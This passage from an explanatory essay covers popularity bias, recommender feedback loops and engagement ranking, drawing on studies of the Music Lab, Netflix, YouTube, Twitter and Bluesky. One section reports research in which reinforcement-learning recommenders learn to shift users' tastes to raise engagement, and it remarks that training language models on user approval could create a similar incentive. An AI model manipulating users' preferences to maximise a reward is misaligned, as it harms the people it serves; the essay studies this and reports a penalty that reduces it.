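A false lead shrinks if the next people choose the leader less often than earlier people did. If 90% of past choices went to the worse option and 70% of newcomers choose it, its share falls. The next group then sees a weaker signal, and fewer of them follow it. If 95% of newcomers choose it, the lead grows. Van de Rijt writes the condition for a lead to last as

$$P(\text{next person chooses A})\ \ge\ \text{share of earlier people who chose A}$$

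where A is the option that fewer people would choose independently. Social influence can therefore be real and still be too weak to keep A ahead.

Van de Rijt concludes that it was too weak in every study he reviewed. In Solomon Asch's conformity studies of the 1950s, people who heard everyone else give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line repeated it 37% of the time. This fell to 9% when one other person had given the right answer. In a laboratory version of the information cascade, people who saw about 90% of earlier participants make the wrong guess followed them 77% of the time. Unlike the perfectly rational people in the restaurant queue, they kept giving weight to their own evidence, so their choices still revealed that evidence.

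In a field experiment on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, van de Rijt and colleagues randomly gave new projects zero, one or four donations. Projects given four attracted about eight times as many further donations as those given none, but less than twice as many as those given one. They were no more likely to reach their funding goal.

His own experiment had 5,068 participants, enough to follow the process to the end, and asked seven questions with two options each. When no counts were shown, between 31% and 41% of people chose the less popular option. He then showed false counts that gave that option about 93% of past choices. The first hundred people who saw the counts split about evenly on average, but later people favoured the better option, and it took the lead on all seven questions. The false counts were small, though, at 100 to 138 choices for one option and 7 to 9 for the other.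 If people respond to proportions, counts a thousand times larger would take about a thousand times as many choices to overturn.

The results were different when popularity also determined what people could choose. In a separate condition, each participant saw only the options chosen by two earlier participants, picked at random. If both had chosen A, the computer recorded A automatically. Let *s* be A's current share and *c* the chance that someone who sees both options chooses A. The next choice is A with probability *s*² + 2*s*(1 − *s*)*c*, so

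$$P(\text{A})-s=s(1-s)(2c-1)$$

A's share falls only if people who see both options choose A less than half the time. They did on five of the questions, so A's lead on those should slowly shrink. On the other two, about elections and environmental ideas, they chose A 54% and 55% of the time, and A became locked in.

Limited exposure also makes recovery much slower. Suppose option A has 93% of past choices, and 40% of people who see both options choose it. If everyone sees both, A gets 40% of the next choices. If exposure follows popularity, A gets almost 92%.

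Ranked lists fall between these cases. In the two-post forum from earlier, suppose A is on top but B is better, so that 40% of A's readers upvote it and 60% of B's readers do. Of 300 visitors, 200 read A and give it 80 upvotes, while 100 read B and give it 60, so A's lead grows. If 90% of B's readers upvoted it, B would get 90 upvotes and start to catch up. B recovers only if its advantage in appeal is greater than A's advantage in exposure.

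Van de Rijt argues that recovery is usually possible in a sorted list, because neighbouring songs get nearly equal exposure, so a better one can climb one place at a time. This worked for most of the 48 songs in the Music Lab. It is less likely to work for a new post on a large platform, which may start far below the point where people stop reading.

Even a lead that must eventually fade can last a very long time. Suppose an urn has 100 balls for A and 10 for B, and each time a ball is drawn, it is put back with another of the same type. If each B ball is twice as likely to be drawn as each A ball because B is better, B catches up after roughly 1,900 draws. If each B ball is only 10% more likely to be drawn, B takes about two trillion draws to catch up.

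### The case for popularity ranking

People need a way to narrow their choices. Salganik and Watts cite an estimate of about 6,500 new major-label albums in a single year, far more than anyone could try. A chart lets each listener benefit from other people's searching. It also helps people find music that others know, which is easier to talk about.

The Music Lab provides some evidence that sorting helped people find songs they liked. In the second experiment, 40% of listens in the sorted worlds led to a download, compared with 38% in the world without counts. In the later run with older participants, the figures were 19% and 14%, and average ratings were also higher in the sorted worlds. If Krumme and colleagues are right that counts did not affect the decision to download, these gains came from people trying better songs.

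But the benefit was small in the second experiment, where people also listened to fewer songs when the list was sorted. They downloaded an average of 1.4 songs each, slightly fewer than the 1.5 in the world without counts. In the later run, participants in the sorted worlds downloaded more, 1.4 songs each compared with 1.2. Sorting may have saved people effort in both cases, but it did not always help them find more music they wanted.

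Van de Rijt suggests that popularity information also helped the Music Lab's rankings improve over time. Early participants had no guidance and many missed the best songs. Later ones mostly tried popular songs, which by then tended to be good. This argument depends on good items becoming popular early and then gaining visibility, which *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality* describes as the assumption behind all popularity ranking. If a post's first votes come from its author's friends, or if visitors read only the top few posts, good items may not become popular early.

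Popularity ranking also creates the herd externality seen in the restaurant queue, because each new download reveals less about the songs as more people follow the chart.

### Hiding, delaying and shuffling

A platform that hides its counts but still sorts by them removes social proof and keeps position bias. In the two-post forum, where nobody looked at the numbers, hiding them would change nothing. The Music Lab's world without counts also had a random order, so its lower inequality does not show what hiding the numbers alone would do. Its participants had no friends or followers on the site, so the experiment could not detect whether people on a social network would change what they post, as well as what they choose, if their likes were hidden.

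There is better evidence for shuffling the order while still showing the counts. Comparing the two Music Lab experiments suggests that this would bring popularity closer to intrinsic appeal and reduce the influence of the first visitors, although the change of layout may explain part of the difference. The drawback is that every visitor has to search. A platform can limit the searching by keeping most of the ranking and reserving a few places for little-seen items, as X's code reportedly does for some posts by small accounts.

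Delaying the counts helps later users in the same way as having the first people in the restaurant queue decide alone. It also limits how much luck affects the relative popularity of equally good songs. If the first 100 people in the urn model chose by tossing a coin and only later people followed popularity, each song's long-run share would usually fall between about 36% and 64%, instead of anywhere from 0 to 100%. The list would also need to be in random order during the delay, because otherwise a song's position would influence the early choices, which are meant to be independent.

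A platform could also sort by the proportion of people who liked an item after trying it. Suppose the song at the top has 500 listens and 100 downloads, while one further down has 20 listens and 10 downloads. The first ranks higher by total downloads, but only 20% of its listeners downloaded it, compared with 50% for the second. The proportion corrects for the top song's extra exposure if similar people try each song. It is unreliable for new items, since a song with one listen and one download would have a perfect score. The platform would still have to show each new song to enough people before ranking it.

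## Recommenders that learn from behaviour they caused

Unlike a popularity chart, which gives everyone the same list, a personalised recommender learns from each user's past behaviour to choose what to show them next. Its earlier recommendations helped produce that behaviour, so it is partly learning from its own effects.

Suppose a music service shows Mia ten songs a week. She likes rock and jazz equally and plays half the songs she is shown from each. In the first week the service happens to show her six rock songs and four jazz songs, and she plays three rock and two jazz. The service counts her plays, classes her as a rock fan, and shows her eight rock songs and two jazz songs the next week. She plays four rock and one jazz. Her record now has seven rock plays and three jazz plays, which looks like even stronger evidence that she prefers rock.

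The service runs a feedback loop. Every week it shows some songs, records the responses, retrains its model on the longer record, and uses the model to choose the next songs. Mia's case is easy to fix because the service has a record of what it showed her. She played half of the rock songs and half of the jazz songs she was shown, so dividing plays by showings correctly gives the same rate for both. But that only works while she still sees both. If jazz disappears from her list, she can't play it, and her record will never show that she likes it.

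Researchers have linked this loop to three effects. The first is popularity bias, which *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (2026) defines as the tendency of recommenders to show well-known items disproportionately often. The second is homogenisation, in which users come to consume the same things, across a whole platform or within clusters of similar users. The third is preference shift, a change in what users actually like.

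These effects can occur separately. A service that sent all its users to the same obscure film would make them more alike without favouring popular films. Mia's record changed although her taste did not, but to find that out the service would have to show her an even mix again and see whether she still played half of each.

### Popularity bias

In 2006 the writer Chris Anderson argued that recommenders mainly help people move from hits to niche products. Fleder and Hosanagar (2009), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, used a simple model to show how the opposite could happen. A shop sells two products, white and black. Left alone, each customer buys white with probability *p*. The shop always recommends whichever product has sold more, and a customer follows the recommendation with probability *r*. The chance that the next customer buys white is therefore

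$$(1-r)p + r \ \text{ if white is ahead,} \qquad (1-r)p \ \text{ if white is behind.}$$

If *p* is 0.7 and *r* is 0.5, these chances are 85% and 35%. White's share of sales settles at one of those two figures, depending on which product gets ahead early. It settles at 85% in 73% of runs. In the other 27%, black ends up with 65% of sales, although customers choosing on their own would have bought white 70% of the time.

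They then simulated 50 consumers and 50 products, using recommenders like those in commercial use. Consumers preferred products close to their own tastes but knew about only some of them. A recommendation made consumers aware of a product and more likely to pick it. The table shows averages over 1,000 simulated markets.

| Recommender | Gini coefficient of sales | Products each consumer knew | Products each consumer bought |
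|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 5.98 | 1.67 |
| What similar customers buy most | 0.81 | 6.33 | 1.47 |
| The same, with popular products marked down | 0.74 | 6.79 | 1.83 |
| List of the five best-sellers | 0.85 | – | – |

When the recommender gave popular products less weight, each consumer bought a wider range, yet total sales became slightly more concentrated. A small example shows how both can happen. Four people each buy a different book, so each book has 25% of sales. A recommender then persuades three of them to buy the fourth person's book, and the fourth person to buy one of theirs. Everyone now owns two books, but one title has half of all sales. People can therefore truthfully report that a recommender helped them discover new things, even as the market as a whole becomes less varied.

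The result also depends on what the recommender replaces. Both personalised systems increased concentration compared with no recommendations, but reduced it compared with a best-seller list.

Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, simulated 20 rounds of the feedback loop with three recommendation algorithms, starting from about a million real film ratings by 6,040 users. In each round, simulated users picked films from their recommendations, and the researchers added the picks to the users' records before retraining the algorithms. The average popularity of the recommended films rose under all three algorithms.

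Suppose a record contains 900 choices of films with an average of 200 ratings each, and the system adds 100 choices of films with an average of 300. The average for the whole record rises to 210, and the next model learns from that record. This loop raises the average only if the recommended films are more popular than those already in the record, and lowers it if they are less popular.

Recent experiments with real users suggest that this can happen. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports on 8.56 million Netflix subscribers between February and April 2025. One group kept the recommender as it stood at the start, while the other got every improvement Netflix released over 60 days. The improved recommender increased total viewing and shifted it from the biggest hits towards moderately popular titles, with little effect on the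 most obscure ones.

The six authors, who all worked at Netflix, explain this by how much data an algorithm needs. When a recommender can't predict who would like a title, it recommends hits instead. A better algorithm needs less data to find a title's audience, which helps moderately popular titles most, because hits already reach the people who want them and obscure titles still generate too little data. If they are right, some popularity bias comes from weak algorithms and may shrink as algorithms improve. But the experiment compared two recommenders, so it can't show whether Netflix viewing is more or less concentrated than it would be without one.

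In a live test on a news site, popularity bias was also lower among readers who got personalised recommendations than in the control group (*Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services*, 2025). Two daily measures of the bias were more than 49% and 44% lower, and a third was 4% lower.

A recommender that improves on average can still serve some users badly. *Investigating Popularity Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems Employed in the Entertainment Domain* (2025) found that two algorithms applied to data from the music site Last.fm recommended popular artists more often. Users with little interest in popular music got the lists most biased towards it.

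### Homogenisation

If two people both love westerns, a good recommender should lead them to many of the same films. Similarity in what users watch is harmful when it goes beyond what their tastes would produce, but this excess is very hard to measure on a real platform because nobody knows users' true tastes.

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, avoided this problem by simulating 100 users with fixed tastes. In each round, new items arrived and each user chose one item, influenced by their tastes and the order of the recommendations. Because the researchers had set the tastes, they could compare each recommender with an ideal one that ranked items by how much each user would enjoy them.

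They paired each user with the most similar other user, according to the recommender, and measured the overlap in what the two had consumed. If each has watched ten films and five are the same, the pair has watched 15 different films, and the overlap is 5/15, or one third.

When the researchers trained the recommenders only once, after 50 rounds, users became slightly more alike than under the ideal recommender, but the difference then faded. When they retrained the recommenders every round, the extra similarity kept growing, with no corresponding gain in how much users enjoyed their choices. Users who lost the most enjoyment compared with the ideal tended to be those whose behaviour had become most like their partner's. This correlation doesn't prove that the similarity caused the loss, because the recommender may serve people with unusual tastes badly, which could produce both.

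The simulation also shows that homogenisation and popularity bias are different. Content filtering, which matches an item's attributes to a user's past choices, made users about as similar to each other as matrix factorisation did, which uses patterns in everyone's choices. But matrix factorisation concentrated consumption on fewer items.

Chaney and colleagues call the underlying problem algorithmic confounding, because the record mixes what people like with what they were shown. It also affects tests of new recommenders. If a site has promoted comedies for years, its records will be full of comedies, and a new system that recommends comedies will look accurate. Chaney and colleagues cite MovieLens, a film site with its own recommender. Many researchers use its published ratings for testing. Mansoury and colleagues used them too, so an earlier recommender had probably influenced their data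 before the first simulated round.

In a simulation by Mansoury and colleagues, men's and women's recorded tastes grew more alike, and women's changed more. Women made up 28% of users and gave a quarter of the ratings, so the algorithms learned mostly from men. The researchers point out that these are changes in recorded tastes, not in what users would really like.

Results from more recent simulations are more mixed. In the online shop modelled in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), some recommenders made users' purchases much more alike, while others made them slightly less alike. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) found, using retail and music data, that the variety of what each person consumed fell over time under every recommender it tested. In Fleder and Hosanagar's simulation, by contrast, one of the two systems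 increased the variety each person bought.

### How much the simulations assume

A simulation can only show what follows from its assumptions, and these often largely determine the results. In Mansoury and colleagues' simulation, users chose films by their position in the list, so they could never reject a list that didn't suit them. In Fleder and Hosanagar's, a recommendation made people more likely to choose a product they already knew. Without that assumption, the Gini coefficient rose by only 1.4% under the basic recommender and fell by 1.4% under the one that gave popular products less weight.

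Real people can also resist recommendations. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) criticises earlier models for assuming that users passively consume everything the system recommends. It cites surveys in which people report choosing strategically, and models users who sometimes ignore recommendations so that their tastes don't change.

Using real data doesn't fully solve the problem. *Stay or Stray* (2026) fitted a model to about 410 million interactions on a commercial music platform, then ran it forward for 100,000 steps. It found that popularity bias emerged in the behaviour simulated over those steps.

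Still, the simulations' results are not just their assumptions restated. Chaney and colleagues did not program their simulated users to imitate one another, and the same users became less alike under the ideal recommender. Fleder and Hosanagar gave popular products less weight to encourage exploration, and sales still became more concentrated in 83% of runs. These results show that the loop can cause harm even when users' tastes never change. They don't show how often it does so on real platforms, where engineers can correct for which items users were shown and users can search for themselves.

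### A sleep reminder that kept people awake

A field experiment on a short-video platform shows the loop operating with real users. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign of videos in which celebrities urged people to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the videos' ranking scores for a randomly chosen group of users. Their late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign week, and their overall use by 2.18%. Use stayed higher for weeks after the platform removed the boost.

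According to the researchers, the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content, so they had few chances to show that they liked it, just as Mia couldn't play jazz that had dropped off her list. The campaign gave them that chance. The recommender learned from their responses and kept recommending related videos after the reminders stopped.

The campaign may have revealed a preference for celebrity videos that the loop had hidden, or it may have created one. Both could explain the higher use, so Luo and colleagues also looked at which videos users received afterwards, how they responded, and whether the effect depended on how much celebrity content they had seen before. They argue that the overall pattern fits a change in the recommender better than persuasion or novelty. Either way, the random assignment shows that a short-lived change in what people saw had lasting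 effects on their use of the platform.

### When changing the user pays

A recommender might also get more engagement by changing what people like. Suppose Omar sees one article a day and clicks on 30% of a varied mix. A football-only feed bores him at first, and he clicks on 20% of its articles for ten days. After that, he cares only about football and clicks on 60%. Over 100 days, the varied mix gets 30 clicks and the football feed gets 56 (2 in the first ten days and 54 in the next 90).

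A system that maximises the chance of the next click would keep the varied mix, since 30% is better than 20%, but one that maximises clicks over 100 days would choose football. It would change Omar's taste because that gets the most clicks, even if nobody programmed it to manipulate him.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) studied this incentive in systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns which actions bring the most reward over time. Each simulated user's tastes were represented by a position on a circle, which could change. In two regions of the circle, users chose less randomly, so a recommender could more reliably offer them something they would engage with. Users also tended to adjust their tastes towards what they expected to see. The system trained for long-term engagement moved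 users far from their original tastes and gathered them in one region. A system trained only for immediate engagement did the same to a lesser degree.

The researchers judged these changes by asking how much users would have valued the items they chose if their tastes had not changed. They also compared users' tastes with those that would have developed under random recommendations, calling the changes in that case natural preference shifts. They then trained another long-horizon system, penalising it for choices that scored badly on these measures.

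| System | Value by users' current tastes | Value by their original tastes | Value by tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The ordinary long-horizon system produced the most engagement, but users would have got almost nothing from its recommendations if they had kept their original tastes. The penalty fixed most of this problem but reduced engagement by about 30%.

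A company can't observe its users' tastes directly, so Carroll and colleagues also proposed a way to estimate them. They train a model on records of what users saw and chose. The model estimates a user's current tastes, and an assumed formula converts these into a predicted choice from the next list. Training adjusts the estimates until the predictions match the real choices. To forecast a new recommender's effect, they have it produce a list, use the model to predict the user's choice, add both to the record, and repeat.

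In the simulation, where the true tastes were known, these estimates ranked the systems correctly but made the ordinary long-horizon system look much safer than it was. Judged by tastes after random recommendations, its estimated score was 2.05 and its true score was −1.09.

Every user in this study was simulated, and the researchers deliberately chose conditions in which manipulation would be rewarded. The results show that a long-horizon system can learn to change its users' tastes when those tastes can shift and the change increases engagement. They do not show whether real people's tastes shift in this way, or whether any commercial system has learned to exploit it. Carroll and colleagues say that nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence of this kind occurs in practice. Training language models on user approval could create a similar incentive to change users.

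Simulating users with language models makes them look more lifelike, but it doesn't answer those questions. In *SimUSER* (2025), 50 language-model agents scrolled through a service that recommended only action and horror films. They then tended to rate those genres higher, especially after more than 20 pages. This resembles the human tendency to like familiar things, but *SimUSER* calls for further validation.

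### What the user wanted and what the recommender added

Platforms often measure a recommender's influence by counting the clicks on its recommendations, which can overstate it. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of someone shopping for winter gloves on Amazon who clicks on a recommended hat. That person might have searched for a hat anyway, in which case the recommendation saved a search but didn't cause the visit to the hat's page. Similarly, about 80% of Netflix viewing comes from recommendations, but people wouldn't necessarily watch 80% less without them.

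The question is more serious when the recommended material is extreme. If someone who watches far-right videos on YouTube keeps getting more of them, the recommender may be causing the habit or responding to it. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) tried to distinguish these explanations using automated accounts that copied real users' behaviour.

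A study of YouTube's recommender selected 125 people from a panel of US desktop users, including many heavy viewers of far-right videos. For each person, four bots first watched the same 60 videos from that person's viewing history, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the person had watched. The other three followed only the recommendations: one always took the top video in the sidebar, one picked at random from the sidebar, and one picked at random from the homepage. The difference between what the first bot and the others watched shows how far the person's actual viewing departed from what the recommender alone would have supplied.

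On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real person did. The gap was small for people who watched centrist news and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. A smaller test with far-left viewers gave similar results. The recommender did not consistently steer the bots towards more or less popular videos.

They also tested how quickly YouTube adapts when someone's viewing changes. After watching 30 far-right videos, bots switched to videos from the history of a person who watched moderate content. Within about 30 more videos, their sidebar recommendations looked like those of a moderate viewer. The homepage adapted more slowly and still showed a few far-right videos after 90. A longer far-right history slowed the homepage further but did not slow the sidebar.

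These findings count against the idea that YouTube's recommender pulls the typical viewer towards extremes, at least in the period studied. YouTube had changed its algorithm in 2019 to reduce borderline content, and the researchers couldn't test the earlier version. The bots also compressed months of viewing into two or three days, and the histories came only from desktop computers. Because the bots picked at random from 30 recommendations, their average pick could be mild even if the list offered plenty of extreme videos to a person looking for them.

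*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) argues that existing audits don't separate a platform's response to a user's behaviour from its response to other information, such as a declared age. It proposes having AI agents behave identically on accounts whose profiles differ.

Neither kind of audit can rule out preference shift. The real people in the YouTube study had already been using the site with its recommender, perhaps for years. If the recommender had gradually given someone a taste for partisan videos, the method would count that taste as the person's own. Bots have no tastes to change, so measuring a shift would require assigning real people to different recommenders for months and then giving them all the same choices.

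## What ranking for engagement selects

A feed can become angrier without anyone's tastes changing. If people reply to posts they dislike, and the software treats each reply as a sign of interest, it will show them more of those posts. Critics of social media often argue that ranking for engagement is bound to have this effect. The argument has three steps:

1. Platforms rank by engagement because they can measure it, whereas they can't measure how much people value a post.
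2. Some posts get more engagement than their value to users would suggest.
3. A ranker that maximises engagement therefore moves those posts up.

Ranking by engagement can put a post people rate lower above one they rate higher, but only if the lower-rated post draws enough extra engagement, compared with the other, to close the gap. Suppose people would rate a post about a street festival 6 out of 10 and a post insulting a rival party 4, and that engagement would otherwise match these ratings. If people stop to argue with the insult and this adds 3 points of engagement, the insult scores 7 and ranks first. If arguing adds only 1 point, the insult scores 5 and stays second. If every post drew the same 3 extra points, the order wouldn't change.

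### What platforms can measure

*Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* also points out that engagement is a stand-in for larger goals. But platforms do collect some direct evidence of value. They survey users about single posts, with questions such as "How interested are you in this post?", and offer buttons for seeing less of something. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) cites a workshop of 18 experts that covered seven large platforms. The experts agreed that many platforms had trained models to predict the survey answers and used the predictions in ranking, and that this can make users more likely to keep returning.

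The first step is therefore too strong. Platforms can measure value, but only for the few posts that people answer questions about, while they record engagement all the time. Having so few answers makes value harder to predict, and engagement still dominates the ranking.

### Clicking on what one dislikes

In a 2018 note, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, accepted something close to the second step. He wrote that wherever a platform draws the line for what it allows, engagement rises as posts approach that line, even when people say afterwards that they dislike the posts. Grüning and Katsaros (2026) cite the note in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* as a reason platforms hide or demote such posts.

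Researchers had also found a link between hostility and engagement in public data, but *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, a well-known 2021 example, states that its results are correlational. Hostile posts might get more engagement because the accounts that write them have more eager followers.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, tested the link with a field experiment. They recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter adverts, to install a browser extension that worked on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. After two weeks of recording, the extension hid toxic text from a randomly chosen group for six weeks without telling them. It hid any text that a classifier predicted at least three in ten people would call toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to make someone leave a discussion.

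The extension hid 7% of the posts, comments and replies that this group would have seen. Their overall engagement fell by 0.054 standard deviations (SD), which is small compared with how much engagement usually varies. The effect was strongest on Facebook, where they spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day, a drop of 9%, and saw 27% fewer adverts. They spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other sites, such as Reddit, where the extension hid nothing.

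The experiment had no group from whom the extension hid harmless posts, so it could not rule out that hiding 7% of any feed makes it less absorbing. The researchers therefore ran a survey experiment with 4,120 other people and showed some of them more toxic posts than the rest. Those shown more were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments under the posts, an increase of 18%, although this took time and earned them nothing.

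People might open the comments because they enjoy a fight, so the researchers also asked participants how much money they would want to read similar posts in future. There was some evidence that participants wanted more for hateful posts than for similar neutral ones, which suggests that they disliked the hateful ones. Swearing made no difference to the amount they wanted, and they found a post full of it more entertaining than a cleaner version. The second step may therefore hold for hatred but not for swearing. In the abstract of their May 2026 revision, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues attribute the extra clicks to curiosity and no longer state that engagement and welfare need not go together.

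Hiding offensive posts had no such effect on Nextdoor, where people join with their real names and home addresses and talk to their neighbours. Grüning and Katsaros report two randomised trials there, each with 100,000 users. The first hid comments only after another member had reported them, which was usually too late, and cut views of offensive comments by 12%. The second scored posts and comments as soon as people wrote them, and cut views of offensive posts by 95%. They found no significant effect in either trial on how often people visited or how much they read or posted.

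The trials were large enough to detect a change of 0.02 SD, less than half the drop in engagement that Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found. One possible explanation for the difference is that there were few offensive comments to hide. Over 30 days before the first trial, members of its control group each saw about two reported offensive comments, out of roughly 330 comment views. Neighbours who know one another's names may also be less drawn to a quarrel than strangers. Either way, offensive posts hold people's attention better in some places than in others.

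### Twitter's timeline against a chronological one

Milli and colleagues tested the third step on Twitter in February 2023 with 806 users in the United States. Each user's browser collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown them. At the same moment, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts that user followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and reported what emotions each author expressed, how each tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also said how far left or right the tweet was, whether it attacked the other side, and how they now felt about each side.

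This is a better test than earlier comparisons of popular and unpopular posts because it includes the chronological timeline. People who follow angry accounts will see angry tweets under any ranking, and that timeline shows how angry their feed would be based only on whom they follow.

Twitter's ranking selected tweets that were more partisan and more hostile to the other side, each by 0.24 SD. After reading them, people felt 0.17 SD worse about the other side and slightly better, by 0.08 SD, about their own. The table shows the differences in anger and in what people wanted to see.

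| Engagement-based timeline compared with chronological | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 SD | +0.75 SD |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 SD | +0.37 SD |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 SD | −0.18 SD |

The last row supports the critics only on politics. Overall, people liked the tweets that Twitter chose slightly more than the newest ones, but they liked the political tweets it chose less than the newest political ones. Readers also reported more of every emotion in the survey with Twitter's ranking, including happiness and anger. Milli and colleagues had predicted that readers would feel happier but less angry, because platforms test whether a ranking brings users back.

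The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter's users overall, and they had to consider even tweets they would normally have scrolled past. They reported their feelings about the other side right after reading a single tweet, so the results are weak evidence about whether a feed changes anyone's attitudes for longer.

Twitter built its ranking for its own purposes, so the results can't show which part of it was responsible. In a later experiment on Bluesky, a network that lets outsiders write their own feeds, researchers led by the psychologist William Brady built the rankings themselves. They randomly assigned 2,000 politically affiliated US users to different feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), the feed that ranked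 posts by predicted engagement contained roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content than a chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. This is good evidence that ranking for engagement is enough to produce the effect, without anything else specific to Twitter.

Engagement ranking doesn't necessarily favour people with extreme politics, because a tweet can be furious or dull whatever its author's politics. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which Twitter staff and academics studied about two million users. They found that the ranking boosted right-leaning politicians and news sources more than left-leaning ones, but they found no evidence that it boosted extreme groups.

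### Ranking by what users say they want

If engagement is a poor guide to what people value, a platform could ask them. Milli and colleagues simulated this using answers they had already collected. They scored each of the roughly 20 tweets from a person's two timelines as 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't. The ten highest-scoring tweets made up a new timeline, with ties broken at random.

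The tweets in this stated-preference timeline expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety, and more happiness, than those Twitter's ranking selected. They were also less partisan and contained fewer attacks on political opponents.

But nearly all the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. The drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before. A Democrat, for example, would see fewer Republicans and fewer insults aimed at Democrats, but about as many insults aimed at Republicans. The new timeline also didn't make people feel significantly better about the other side than Twitter's did.

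This trade-off may be avoidable. Tweets could get only three possible scores, so many tied, and Milli and colleagues also tried breaking ties in favour of the less hostile tweets. That version contained far fewer hostile tweets without showing people more from their own side. The simulation also had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of them already selected for engagement. People might be glad to read civil tweets from their opponents if the pool included them.

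### Likes, reposts and replies

Engagement includes many actions, some closer to people's values than others. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied 715 US users of X in autumn 2024. They asked how much each person cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and protecting nature, and used a language model to judge which values each post expressed. They then compared the posts that the For You feed favoured with those it passed over, using only posts from accounts that people followed.

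The researchers compared rankings of values using a correlation that runs from 1, for a perfect match, to −1, for the exact reverse. The correlation averaged 0.30 between people's own values and those in posts from the accounts they followed, but was −0.15 between their values and those the feed favoured. People had chosen accounts that broadly shared their values, but the feed tended to pick posts from those accounts that expressed the values they cared less about. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the Republican figure was slightly positive.

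The same measure for people's own actions may explain why.

| Match between a user's values and the posts they acted on | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Likes | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Replies | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People repost and like what they agree with, but they also reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of the actions, but code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At 27 times the weight, and if reposts count the same as likes, replies would supply about two-thirds of the total score. If a reply instead counts ten times as much as a like, as reported for X's 2026 code, replies would supply about 42%.

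This explanation is plausible, but it depends on very little data. Epstein and colleagues had 961 labelled actions from 149 people, and only about 65 of those actions (6.8%) were replies. They say the mechanism still needs to be tested experimentally. If the explanation is right, the weights cause part of the mismatch, and a platform could reduce it by giving replies less weight while still ranking by engagement.

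### When the most active users count for more

Engagement ranking can also favour extreme content when everyone likes and shares only what they value, if people with strong views do so more often than others. In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) modelled this process and tested the model on people.

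Users and news articles in the model each have a political position: −2 (extreme left), −1, 0, 1 or 2 (extreme right). Users arrive one at a time, see a ranked list of articles and click on one. Two things affect the click. People tend to choose articles near the top, and they tend to choose articles from their own side. The chance that a user with position *u* clicks on article *n* is

$$P(n)=\frac{\beta^{N-r_n}\,C_{s_n,u}}{\sum_{m}\beta^{N-r_m}\,C_{s_m,u}}$$

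where *N* is the number of articles, $r_n$ is the article's place in the list, $s_n$ is its position, and $C_{s_n,u}$ is how often such users choose articles with that position when place plays no part. The number β measures position bias. D'Ignazi and colleagues estimated it at 1.09, so an article in first place is about 2.2 times as likely to get a click as the same article in tenth place (1.09⁹ ≈ 2.2).

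After clicking, the user may like or share the article. A click alone adds 1 point to the article's popularity, and a click followed by a like or share adds 1 + η points. The platform sets the reward η. If a group likes or shares after a fraction *h* of its clicks, each click by the group adds on average

$$1+\eta h$$

With η = 0, every group adds 1 point per click. With η = 100, a group that likes or shares after half its clicks adds an average of 51 points per click, and a group that does so after 35% of them adds 36, so each click by the more active group counts for about 42% more. A much smaller reward produces most of this gap. With η = 10, the averages are 6 and 4.5, a difference of 33%.

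The platform also sets the degree of personalisation, λ. Left, centre and right users each have their own list, and a click by someone in another group counts for only 1 − λ of its normal value. With λ = 0, everyone sees the same list. With λ = 1, each group's list depends only on what its own users do.

Together the two settings can move moderates towards the extremes. Moderate and extreme left-wing users see the same ranked list. The extreme users like and share more, so the articles they prefer rise, and with λ = 1, clicks from the centre and right don't push those articles back down. Position bias then leads moderates to click on them more often because they are near the top, which makes them more popular even if the moderates' preferences stay the same.

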